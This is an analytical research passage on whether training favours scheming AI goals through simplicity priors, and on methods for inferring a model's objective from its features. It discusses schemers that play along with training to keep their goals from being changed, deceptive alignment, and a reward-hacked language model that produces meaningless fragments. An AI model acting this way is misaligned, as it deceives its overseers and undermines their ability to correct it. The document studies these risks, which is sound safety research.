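*Conditioning Predictive Models* then adds a complication for prediction. A predictor also needs some notion of which data it is predicting, which the paper calls its camera. A camera might be "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and the model has to extend this to cases that never came up in training, such as a future in which nobody collects the data. A schemer also needs a camera, to track how well its own goal is being met, for instance by counting paperclips. The paper therefore expects the outcome to depend on which camera is simpler, and suggests collecting training data in as simple a way as possible to keep the honest predictor's camera simple.

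Robert Kirk raised a more basic objection in the comments on Hubinger's talk (evhub, 2022). A schemer does well in training by planning around its designers' objective, so its world model must already contain that objective and some way to refer to it. An honest model with the same world model could use the same reference as its goal. Kirk argued that if the world model and the goal share one set of internal concepts, the goal is only a weighted combination of those concepts (the form $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$ from the previous section) and is very simple to specify in either model. If he is right, Hubinger's comparison no longer favours the schemer.

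Kirk's objection works only if the network stores the concept where a goal can refer to it. Suppose a network's weights contain little more than the laws of physics and a powerful reasoning procedure, and it derives everything else, including what people want, while running. An honest model's weights would then have to encode how to derive the right concept, whereas a schemer would derive it anyway while planning. Current language models don't look much like this. They recall a huge number of facts directly, which is faster than deriving them, and researchers can find many human concepts in their activations.

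### How many parameters could a simpler goal save?

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith tries to quantify the schemer's advantage. He distinguishes two ways to measure simplicity. One is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, which varies with the language chosen. The other, which he often prefers, is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Parameters are a resource available to training, and those that one algorithm doesn't use can raise the reward by serving another purpose.

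Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters it takes to represent a concept at all. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and devotes at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, to concepts as complex as honesty. If it knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters:

$$\frac{0.01\times10^{12}}{10^{4}}=10^{6}.$$

A schemer whose goal took a single parameter and didn't use the concept of honesty would save at most 999,999 parameters, or a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative, noting that an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the limit would be 20,000 parameters each. The division assumes that concepts don't share parameters. With superposition, one concept could use more parameters than its share, though many of them would also be used for other things.

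The saving is probably much smaller than this, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to play along with training that rewards it. The schemer saves only the extra parameters needed to pursue honesty once the concept is there. Carlsmith thinks this saving is plausibly extremely small, since training may be able to reuse most of the parameters that already represent the concept.

His example compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic of imperfection and impermanence. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once a network has learned both concepts, pursuing wabi-sabi may not take more parameters. In Hubinger's picture, the network has what Carlsmith calls a goal slot, which might contain something like "go for that", with "that" pointing to a concept elsewhere in the network. It isn't obvious why a more complicated concept should need a longer pointer.

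Some goals might still be simpler if the network stores its concepts in something like a database, with the simple ones first. Carlsmith imagines pleasure, which takes 23 parameters to represent, as entry 15, and wabi-sabi, which takes 10,000, as entry 125,355. In binary, the first address has 4 digits and the second has 17, so pointing at wabi-sabi takes 13 more bits. But this requires a network that stores and looks up concepts in a particular way, and Carlsmith notes that it doesn't explain why a concept that takes fewer parameters to represent should also take fewer bits to point at. The counting scheme assumes that every address has the same length, in which case 17 bits are enough for any of 131,072 concepts and neither goal has an advantage.

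The argument for schemers doesn't need the link between storage and address. Suppose the goal that the designers specified is at entry 12,634 and "get reward in this training episode" is at entry 35,364. Many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, so there may well be one among the first hundred entries. Its address would take at most 7 bits, compared with 14 for the designers' goal and 16 for reward. Schemers' goals needn't be simpler on average, as long as there are enough of them that one has a short address. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the simplicity argument, if one considers only the finished models and not how training reaches them.

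He then bounds the advantage. Suppose that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion, any of which could become a goal. There are $2^{50}$ strings of 50 bits, so each concept could have its own as an address, and an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest honest goal has a roughly average address and each bit takes one parameter, then pointing at it takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest schemer's goal, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

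A quadrillion concepts is a generous assumption, at a thousand concepts per parameter. With a million concepts, the bound would be 20 bits. The bound also assumes that the honest goal takes about an average number of bits to specify. Its address could be longer than 50 bits if the code gives short addresses to other concepts, and the goal will need several pointers if no single concept captures what the designers want.

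### Fifty bits can be negligible or decisive

Under the prior $2^{-L}$, saving even 50 parameters out of a trillion favors the simpler goal by over a quadrillion to 1, counting one bit per parameter. The table lists other figures from the debate on the same basis.

| Difference in length | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds under $2^{-L}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 13 bits (pleasure and wabi-sabi) | 1 in 77 billion | 8,192 to 1 |
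| 50 bits (bound on pointer cost) | 1 in 20 billion | 1.1 quadrillion to 1 |
| 999,999 bits (cost of a whole concept) | about 1 in a million | about $10^{301{,}030}$ to 1 |

The second column matters if training favours simple goals because they leave parameters free for other work. Saving 50 parameters then adds only as much reward as 50 parameters can produce elsewhere, which must be close to nothing in a network with a trillion. Random variation between training runs would probably outweigh it. Carlsmith finds the freeing of parameters the most compelling reason to expect training to favour simple goals, and his estimates are reassuring if that is the reason.

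The third column holds only if training produces a given model with probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. In that case, the gap in bits matters and the size of the network doesn't. Carlsmith says Hubinger has something like this in mind, but Carlsmith doesn't take it for granted. Hubinger thinks that if the gap favours schemers over honest models by 10 bits, a modest intervention in training might close it, but 10,000 bits might require fundamentally different training methods. When a commenter asked about doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception, Hubinger replied that this amounts to only 1 or 2 bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small in either direction in almost any training setup.

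There is some evidence for a bias of the second kind. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* cites experiments in which the probability that training arrives at a particular network is fairly similar to the probability of getting that network by drawing weights at random and keeping only draws that fit the data. Random weights also tend to produce simple functions. Carlsmith mentions an experiment with a small network that maps several binary inputs to one binary output. Before any training, functions that compress well are more probable in this network.

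This evidence bears only indirectly on pointer costs. The experiment measured the complexity of a small network's entire input-output function, and nobody has shown that the same relation holds for the small part of a large network that determines its goal. There is also a theoretical result, the Levin bound, under which the probability of drawing a function $f$ at random is at most about $2^{-K(f)}$. Carlsmith suspects that this bound is not very informative, because one can always design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever is probable. That would come close to what he calls trivial simplicity, where "simpler" is used to mean "more probable".

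One parameter also doesn't have to correspond to one bit. The probability that a random draw produces the pointer depends on how many settings of the weights would produce it. If 50 binary choices all have to come out one particular way, the probability is $2^{-50}$. If a thousand different arrangements would work equally well, the probability is about a thousand times higher, and the pointer's effective length is about 40 bits.

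The weaker prior $2^{-\beta L}$ from the previous section covers the cases in between. With $\beta=1$, a 50-bit difference in length is decisive. With $\beta=0.1$ it gives odds of 32 to 1, and with $\beta=0.01$ odds of 1.4 to 1, which a little evidence about behaviour would outweigh. We can't determine $\beta$ from Carlsmith's bound, because it limits only the length of the pointer and not how strongly training responds to length.

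### A prediction about hydrogen

Suppose that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of physics. Carlsmith points out that if training selects strongly for simplicity and the route it takes doesn't matter, we should expect the model to have this goal, even if training consisted only of collecting gold coins and hydrogen never came up. This counts against the idea that training selects so strongly for simple goals.

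He is sceptical of such predictions, which also conflict with most accounts of how schemers might arise. In these accounts, a model trained to get gold coins usually ends up with a related goal, such as getting gold things forever. The CoinRun agent fits this pattern, since going right and reaching the wall were both closely tied to getting the coin. But this is only weak evidence, because the agent's world contained little besides coins, walls and enemies, with no obvious equivalent of hydrogen to pursue.

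One could reply that concepts that matter in training become easier to point at. Carlsmith suggests an analogy with people, for whom "threat" is presumably a simpler concept than "hydrogen" because threats mattered more to our ancestors. This reply makes the prediction more sensible but also weakens the case for schemers. Few concepts matter more in training than the designers' goal and the reward, so these would become easier to point at as well.

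Very strong selection also weakens one motive for scheming. A model might play along in training to keep its goal from being changed, but playing along won't protect the goal if training will keep simplifying it whatever the model does.

All of this assumes that the route through training doesn't matter much. Hubinger's talk separately considers the case where it does, in which a network first picks up rough goals that correlate with reward, and its final goals depend on which changes improve its performance at each step. Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that the route doesn't matter, but thinks both are plausible. If the route does matter, an analyst should care less about which goal is shortest and more about which features the network had as its goals formed.

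Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the differences may be quite small. That seems right if simplicity matters because it frees up parameters. Under the other reading, we would need a separate argument that a few dozen bits are too few to matter.

### Compressed concepts and simple goals

Another argument for expecting simple goals is that intelligence consists largely of finding patterns, and a mind that has found a pattern can store it instead of all the details. On this view, more capable systems should have more compressed representations. Since goals are among the things a system represents, they should become simpler too.

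On this view, the simplest goals are ones that can be scored separately in each small region of space and then added up, with no limit on where they apply. One can count copies of a tiny molecular pattern in a cubic nanometre, but it makes no sense to ask how much freedom there is in one. Restricting a goal to "this room" also makes it more complicated, because the goal then has to define what counts as a room. If so, very intelligent systems may tend towards filling the universe with some small pattern that means nothing to us. Rewarding good behaviour might not prevent this, because if a model behaves well only to serve some further goal, training can keep simplifying that goal without changing what the model does.

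The main difficulty is that "compressed" and "simple" describe different things. A representation is compressed if the feature map $\phi$ outputs a few active features that describe each input well enough to predict and act on it. A goal is simple if the function that scores the world is easy to specify. A feature map that compresses well may be very hard to specify, since turning a photograph into one active latent for "dog" can take millions of parameters. Compression doesn't keep the description of the goal's weights $\theta$ short either. In a dictionary of 1,024 latents with about 20 active at a time, a goal can still put weight on 500 of them, and specifying which 500 takes more than 1,000 bits.

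Someone who accepts the compression argument can answer that the representation of "dog" should include everything needed to use the concept, such as the neurons for fur, mouth, nose and barking. If we count only the neuron for "dog", every concept with its own neuron is equally simple, which doesn't seem like a useful notion of simplicity. One could reply that the single neuron is enough for many purposes. If you only want to know whether the thing in front of you will bark, knowing that it is a dog is almost all you need.

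This disagreement matters for goal priors because the counting scheme makes every concept with its own latent equally simple. Under that scheme, "dog" takes 10 bits. If "dog" has to be named together with the four features just listed, it takes 43 bits, like any other goal with five features. The lower figure is appropriate if training can make dogs a goal by connecting one existing latent to the network's choice of actions, and the higher one if training has to connect the parts separately. Kirk and Carlsmith give reasons to expect something closer to the lower figure, but the answer depends on how a particular network is wired. Measuring extractability could provide some evidence.

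A goal's description can get shorter as a system learns, even if the goal itself stays the same. For example, a system that wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers up to 10 can describe this goal as "pick an even number" once it learns about even numbers. New concepts can also make an old goal harder to state. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round can keep the original goal only by describing an imaginary flat world in detail. They would more naturally adopt a nearby goal that is simple in the new terms, such as going into space. An analyst who takes a dictionary from a network halfway through training may therefore assign goals quite different description lengths from one who waits until the end.

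### The goal alone or all the weights that serve it

So far, "simple" has described the goal on its own. The behavioural selection model, a framework proposed in 2025 for predicting AI systems' motivations, also takes the rest of the network into account. In this model, a system's behaviour is the product of many internal computations, and a computation gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce that computation. A motivation is fit to the extent that it causes its own reinforcement.

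In a simplified version of the model, at least three kinds of motivation are maximally fit. A system can pursue reward itself, a long-term goal it can reach only by being trained and deployed, or a mix of narrower goals that together earn full reward. Fitness doesn't distinguish between these, so the model adds implicit priors, which cover everything else that makes one motivation more likely than another. This resembles Bayesian inference, with fitness in place of the likelihood. Since real training doesn't optimise behaviour perfectly, it might produce a motivation with a high prior even if that motivation isn't the fittest.

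Simplicity is only one of these priors. Many long-term goals lead to scheming, which favours schemers, but schemers also need extra reasoning, which takes time and counts against them. Learning to imitate human text also still has a considerable influence on how current language models behave. The designers' intended goal may be more likely to be learned if training material describes it prominently.

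A simplicity prior can apply to a goal in isolation or to the whole configuration of weights involved in pursuing it, and these can give opposite answers. Suppose a network has to do well in 20 kinds of task. A patchwork might need 10 bits for each aim and 10 for the condition that activates it, or 400 bits in total. A single general goal might take 50. But the general goal works only if the network can also figure out what it requires in each task, and if that machinery takes another 500 bits, the patchwork is simpler overall. If the network already has the machinery for other reasons, the general goal is simpler again. (These numbers are invented.)

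Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree on the same issue. Hubinger holds that a schemer needs more computation than an honest model but no more complexity, because it can work out its strategy as it runs. Carlsmith suspects that reasoning about when to play along and when to defect could require its own parameters. Training might also never exercise the part of a schemer that would stop it from seeking reward. Losing that part would then make the model simpler, and the schemer might turn into a system that just wants reward.

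The prior in the previous section applies to goals in isolation. In CoinRun it assigns "go right" and "get the coin" 10 bits each. In the whole network, going right may need little more than a tendency to press one button and jump over obstacles, while getting the coin also requires connections that change the agent's route according to where the coin is. A prior over whole configurations would then favour "go right", which is what the agent learned. But nobody has counted the weights involved, and such an explanation is easy to find when the result is already known.

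## Can a model's objective be inferred as a weighting of its own features?

Several groups have inferred rewards by finding weights on learned features that fit observed behaviour. An early example is Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), a method for learning Atari games from recordings of play. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) gave it 12 mediocre recordings of each game, ranked from worst to best, with the on-screen scores masked.

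They first trained a network to compress each screen $s$ into 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. Its training tasks included predicting the next screen, the player's action between two screens and the time that separates them, so the 64 numbers had to capture several aspects of the game. They then froze the network and wrote the reward for a screen as $w\cdot\phi(s)$. If $\Phi_i$ is the sum of $\phi$ over all the screens in recording $i$, the total reward for that recording is $w\cdot\Phi_i$. The likelihood follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability of ranking recording $j$ above recording $i$ is

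$$P(j \text{ above } i\mid w)=\frac{e^{w\cdot\Phi_j}}{e^{w\cdot\Phi_i}+e^{w\cdot\Phi_j}}.$$

Twelve recordings make 66 pairs. Because every candidate $w$ reuses the same sums $\Phi_i$, a laptop could draw 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to train a new game-playing agent for every candidate reward, which took more than 10 hours for a single sample.

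Agents trained on the posterior's average reward outscored the best recording in all five games. The inferred reward was also hard to raise through activity alone. In the shooting game Beam Rider, it was much lower for a person who moved and fired but avoided hitting enemies than for a good player.

Keeping the whole posterior helped with a different failure, the overrating of an agent that did nothing. In Beam Rider, this agent survived for almost 100,000 steps and scored zero, but its average predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents. Its predicted return varied widely across the sampled rewards, with a 5th percentile of −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that partly trained agent. A single best estimate of the reward would have hidden this variation.

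Bayesian REX doesn't favour simple goals. Brown and colleagues fixed the length of $w$ at 1 and treated every direction alike, except that the worst recording had to have a non-negative return. The 64 features come from a network they trained on the recordings, not from the player whose goal they were inferring. If a player cares about something $\phi$ leaves out, no weighting can express it, and the posterior may still be narrow. Brown and colleagues list detecting a missing feature as future work.

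### Auditing a detoxified language model

An analyst inferring a language model's goal can read that model's own features, as *The Alignment Auditor* does. Bou and colleagues began with six models of up to about a billion parameters and later added one with 8 billion. They trained a copy of each by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text, with a separate toxicity classifier supplying the reward. The original and the trained copy then continued the same prompts for about 20 tokens. The audit tries to recover the reward from these pairs of continuations, each labeled with the model that wrote it.

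To get the features $\phi(o)$ of a continuation $o$, they averaged the model's internal states over its tokens and standardised each dimension to the same mean and spread, a step that itself affects the prior. The candidate goals are weighted sums $\theta\cdot\phi(o)$. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with equal spread in every direction, and the likelihood is again Bradley–Terry:

$$p(\theta)=\mathcal N(0,\sigma_0^2 I),\qquad P(o^+\succ o^-\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))}}.$$

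Here $o^+$ is the trained copy's continuation, $o^-$ is the original's, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that sets how reliably the higher-scoring text is preferred. With $\alpha=1$, if a goal scores $o^+$ two points higher than $o^-$, then $o^+$ has an 88% chance of being preferred.

This posterior has no exact formula, so they approximated it with a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations between weights. They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They repeated the procedure for helpfulness, replacing the toxicity classifier with a different reward model.

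| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Guessing would rank half the pairs correctly. AUROC is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5 there too. The toxicity results are well above chance and improve with model size. The helpfulness results are weaker and hardly improve.

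The percentage of pairs ranked correctly is an imperfect measure of whether the audit found the goal. On a set of high-risk prompts, only about 12–26% of the original models' continuations were toxic. If toxicity rates were similar in the audit, most pairs contained no toxic text, and part of the inferred reward's accuracy could come from other differences between the two models' writing.

Bou and colleagues therefore added a more demanding test, training the original 1B model on the inferred reward. The reward from any of rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did, and the text stayed fluent. With the reward from round one, the model learned to reward-hack, that is, to earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It produced meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words.

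This would have been hard to predict from accuracy on pairs. In a separate comparison, single-round inference ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.2% from five rounds. Rewards that rank the pairs about equally well can still train very different models, which is the same non-identifiability seen in CoinRun, here in a language model.

### How much did the posterior narrow?

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the plausible weights occupy less volume. It was −196 for the 1B model with one round and −897 after five, and −1,285 for the 8B model. They conclude that sequential updates reduce this ambiguity and that rewards are more identifiable in larger models.

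These totals look less impressive per weight. The 1B model's states have 2,048 dimensions and the 8B model's have 4,096. The log-determinant here is the sum of the log variances, so the typical variance per weight is $e^{-897/2048}\approx0.65$ for the smaller model and $e^{-1285/4096}\approx0.73$ for the larger one. If the variances started at 1, the typical weight kept about two-thirds of its variance, and the larger model's weights were less well determined than the smaller model's.

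The narrowing of the posterior, from −196 to −897, must come from additional data or from the approximation, not from splitting the updating into five rounds. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive at once or in batches.

The approximation is a serious problem for this purpose. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun's training levels. The comparisons then determine only the sum of their two weights and never how it divides between them. Give each weight a prior variance of 1 and, to keep the algebra simple, treat each comparison as one unit of Gaussian evidence about the sum. After $n$ comparisons,

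$$\text{exact variance of each weight}=\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{1}{1+2n}\right),\qquad \text{approximate variance}=\tfrac{1}{1+n}.$$

After 99 comparisons the exact variance is still just over 0.5, but an approximation without correlations gives 0.01. The approximation makes both weights look almost certain, with the total divided equally between coin and wall, even though the data can't distinguish the two. An analyst watching the log-determinant would see steady progress. We don't know how strongly the features in the language models were correlated, but neighbouring dimensions of a network's state usually aren't independent.

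Bou and colleagues also propose using the posterior to flag unusual inputs. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward identified the resulting texts with an AUROC of 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.55–0.58 for the toxicity classifier's score. This seems useful for spotting unusual inputs, but it is weaker evidence about goals. The variance of the reward for a text is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2\phi_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the posterior variance of weight $i$. If these variances are all similar and the features are standardised, the sum is roughly proportional to the squared distance of the text from an average text. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and a measure of distance from the training data, and much of that correlation probably follows from this algebra.

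They caution mainly that a linear reward is restrictive and that a weak feature map can hide the task's structure and make the weights harder to identify. They suggest sparse priors as future work. Without a sparse prior, the audit takes its goal vocabulary from the model but has no simplicity prior based on that vocabulary.

Bou and colleagues compared models of different sizes, each with its own features, but never tested two feature maps on the same model, so we can't tell whether the audited model's own features worked better than another network's features or a list of human concepts would have. They also knew the goal in advance because they had trained it into the model. A harder test would be for one team to train a model towards a secret goal and another team to infer it. An even harder test would use a case like CoinRun, in which the network learned something other than the goal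 its trainers rewarded.

### Rewards over sparse autoencoder features

The dimensions of a language model's state are hard to interpret, so an obvious next step is to replace them with a sparse autoencoder's latents. Two studies have tried something close to this, though neither infers a full posterior over goals.

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues studied what small language models learn from feedback. In one task they rewarded three models for writing positive text, using a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers whose parameters had changed most, then trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' outputs to estimate how much reward each word implied.

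For a sentence such as "That movie was great", the probe's training target was the distance between the model's activations for "great" and for the neutral "okay", rather than the word's rating. For "awful", the target was the negative of the corresponding distance. If the model had learned the ratings accurately, the probe should have given higher estimates to words with higher ratings.

This worked poorly for individual words. The rank correlation between estimates and ratings, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly, was 0.093, 0.042 and 0.023 in the three models, and only the first was statistically significant. But the probes got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. Accuracy was at least 99.8% on two simpler tasks, which only required the probe to classify text as rewarded or not.

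Neither the signs nor the near-perfect accuracy shows that the models pursue anything. The researchers supplied the signs when they labelled examples as positive or negative, and almost any language model represents plainly toxic and plainly harmless text differently. Marks and colleagues got better evidence by asking GPT-4 which autoencoder features were relevant to sentiment and setting those features to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. So these features contributed to the rewarded behaviour in two of the three models, but most of that behaviour remained without them. Marks and colleagues caution that autoencoders can learn features that the network doesn't have, or combinations of several features.

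Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model called SARM, which scores answers using a weighted sum of latents. SARM got the best overall score of the models they compared on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. The version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. A weighted sum of latents can therefore express quite a complicated set of preferences. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on a single safety-related latent, scores for safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

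SARM's weights describe the preferences of the people who ranked the training answers, not the language model's own objective. Zhang and colleagues also froze the autoencoder's encoder but kept training the layers below it, so the network could change what activated each latent. When they replaced the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell only to 68.4. The pretrained features helped, but the layers below could evidently adapt to a largely arbitrary set of latents. An auditor should not allow such retraining while inferring a network's goal, because the result may describe a goal that the original network never had.

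In an extended version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues varied the autoencoder of a smaller model. Scores ranged only from 62.5 to 63.9 as the number of latents varied from 8 to 32 times the width of the network's states. The choice of layer made a much larger difference: the score was 36.2 at layer 7 and 64.2 at layer 21. An analyst can therefore use fit to the data to rule out a layer that is too early, but has little reason from fit to choose one number of latents over another.

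### Eight features with names

By contrast, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, choose the features themselves. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, five topic proportions and the answer's length. Adding their squares and pairwise products gives 44 terms. A logistic classifier learns weights on these terms to separate expert answers from a model's own. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is the expert's.

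They used GPT-5.1's answers for adults and for children as the expert examples and fitted separate weights for each audience. The classifiers distinguished these answers from another model's with an AUROC of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. But the reward wasn't very good at choosing among one model's answers. When it picked the best of 16, a judge preferred its choice to a random one in 58.2% of non-tied comparisons.

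Training on the reward worked better. A small model fine-tuned on the expert answers beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons, and further training with PARED raised this win rate to 85.8%. Training the same fine-tuned model instead to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered the win rate to 73.8%. The inferred weighting therefore added something beyond those two scores.

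People can read a PARED reward directly. If it favours long answers, the weights on length will show it, and Wiliński and colleagues found that a model could exploit length as a shortcut. The disadvantage, which AlphaZero's unnamed chess concept illustrates, is that a preference for anything outside the eight features can appear only as weights on named features that correlate with it. A strong weight on length might therefore stand for thoroughness, caution or something that nobody has named. PARED trains a model to imitate demonstrations, and its developers don't present the reward as the expert's real goal.

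### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

All these methods have to assume something about how an agent turns its goal into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, explains why a preference for simple explanations can't replace that assumption. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. A planner $p$ and a reward $R$ together explain the agent if $p(R)=\pi$.

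For any reward whatever, some planner makes the pair fit. The CoinRun agent might want to go right and be good at it, or it might want the coin and have a blind spot for coins that aren't beside a wall. There are also three degenerate explanations that fit every agent:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows $\pi$ | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and acts by reflex |
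| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | It wants to do anything else and always fails |

These degenerate pairs are provably among the simplest explanations. If $(p, R)$ is the simplest planner and reward that fit, a very short program can compute $\pi$ by running $p$ on $R$, and another very short program can turn $\pi$ into any row of the table. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair. A similar argument shows that the opposite reward also fits and is almost as simple. If $-p$ is the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, and the new pair is only a few bits longer because it needs two minus signs.

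More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of $\pi$. The result does depend on the programming language, as any description length does. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are much more complex than the degenerate ones. This may not hold for a small network trained on a simple reward, but even then, a preference for simplicity would at best rank the sensible explanation roughly equal to the degenerate ones.

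Penalising only the complexity of the reward, as a goal prior does, makes matters worse, because an agent with no goal then scores best. In the counting scheme, the goal with the shortest description is $\theta=0$, which uses no features. It is also the most probable single point under the Gaussian prior in *The Alignment Auditor*.

### What the likelihood assumes

The audit escapes this result through its likelihood. To calculate how probable a policy is under a given reward, one has to average over planners:

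$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula puts all of $P(p)$ on one planner, a noisy chooser that tends to pick the text with the higher reward. An agent with $\theta=0$ would then choose at random, so the explanation that the model has no goal fits the data poorly. Fixing $\alpha$ as a positive number rules out the agent that always fails. The data couldn't rule it out, because $\alpha$ and $\theta$ enter the formula only as a product, and reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. For the same reason, the data can't distinguish a strong preference pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued carefully.

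In the detoxification experiment, it was reasonable to assume that the trained copy's text was an improvement on the original's, because Bou and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to increase the copy's reward. When nobody knows a model's goal, the same assumption makes every systematic side effect of training look like a preference. If detoxification happened to make answers shorter, an auditor would conclude that the model values brevity.

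The assumption doesn't rule out the agent that wants to do exactly what it does. Because the audit treats each prompt and answer as a complete episode, its planner is a noisy version of the one in the table's second row. If the reward could be any function of the prompt $q$ and the answer $o$, then the reward that best fits the pairs would be, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$\alpha R(q,o)=\log\frac{\pi_E(o\mid q)}{\pi_B(o\mid q)},$$

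where $\pi_E$ and $\pi_B$ are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to the answer. This reward values each answer by how much more likely training made it. It fits perfectly whatever the model's goal is, and it only restates the change in behaviour.

A feature basis helps here. A weighted sum of an answer's features usually can't reproduce that ratio exactly, so the fit captures only its main regularities, such as fewer insults. This protection depends on having far more data than features. With 2,048 weights, one can rank any 2,048 pairs perfectly, even if the labels are random, as long as the differences in features are linearly independent. The audit's prompts came from a collection of about 99,000, so it could use far more pairs than that. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents would remove much of this margin, and the protection would then depend more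 on a sparse prior.

The features don't help with the choice of planner, at least as these studies use them, because $\phi(o)$ describes a finished answer and contains no information about the computation that chose it. Armstrong and Mindermann show why that computation matters with an example in which Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If she wants the money, she could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call because it is high. If she wants to flatter Bob, she could estimate it from his confident manner and call because it is low.

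She makes the same decision in both cases, but her algorithm reveals what she wants. If an analyst could find the estimate of winning inside a network and see whether a higher value made a call more or less likely, they could determine the sign of the reward without assuming it. This works only if the variable really is an estimate of winning, which takes further experiments on the network to establish.

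## Do trained agents hold their goals in features that can be found?

A goal prior built on features assigns zero probability to any goal those features can't express. How serious this is depends on where trained networks store their goals, and several groups have searched agents' internals for them. They have usually found features for things a goal could refer to, such as a coin or a target square. Showing that these features cause the agent to pursue those things has been harder.

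### Coins and buzzsaws in a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a network on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and then looked for the features behind its value estimates. The value of a frame is roughly the network's estimate of the probability that the agent will finish the level. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of one hidden layer on frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the value. Each activation's share of the value is its entry in

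$$A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula scales the activations up from zero and adds up the effect of each one along the way. The shares sum to $F(A(x))-F(0)$, so they account for the whole value apart from a fixed baseline. If $F$ were a weighted sum, each share would be a weight times an activation, as in $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$. In a real network, the effective weight can change from frame to frame.

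They then compressed the shares from a few thousand frames with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. Each pattern gives a direction in activation space. Four directions were enough to pick out coins, buzzsaws (a stationary obstacle), enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Coins usually raised the value and hazards usually lowered it. In one frame, ten combinations of feature and screen position accounted for more than 80% of the total effect, which is encouraging for a prior that favours goals with few features.

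To check that the agent used these features, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the buzzsaw direction. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, and other failures barely changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit removed only about two-fifths of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws, and repeated edits removed at most about half without harming its other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Their other edit concerned left-moving enemies, so neither tests whether the coin feature guides the agent towards the coin.

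The coin's share of the value is also hard to interpret, because the coin and the long wall always appear together. If the correct value rises by 2 percentage points when they come into view, the network could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. An analyst who took these numbers as the agent's goal would mistakenly conclude that it dislikes walls.

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in agents trained on many different levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently picked out the same relevant objects. The table gives averages over two training runs and both judges.

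| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
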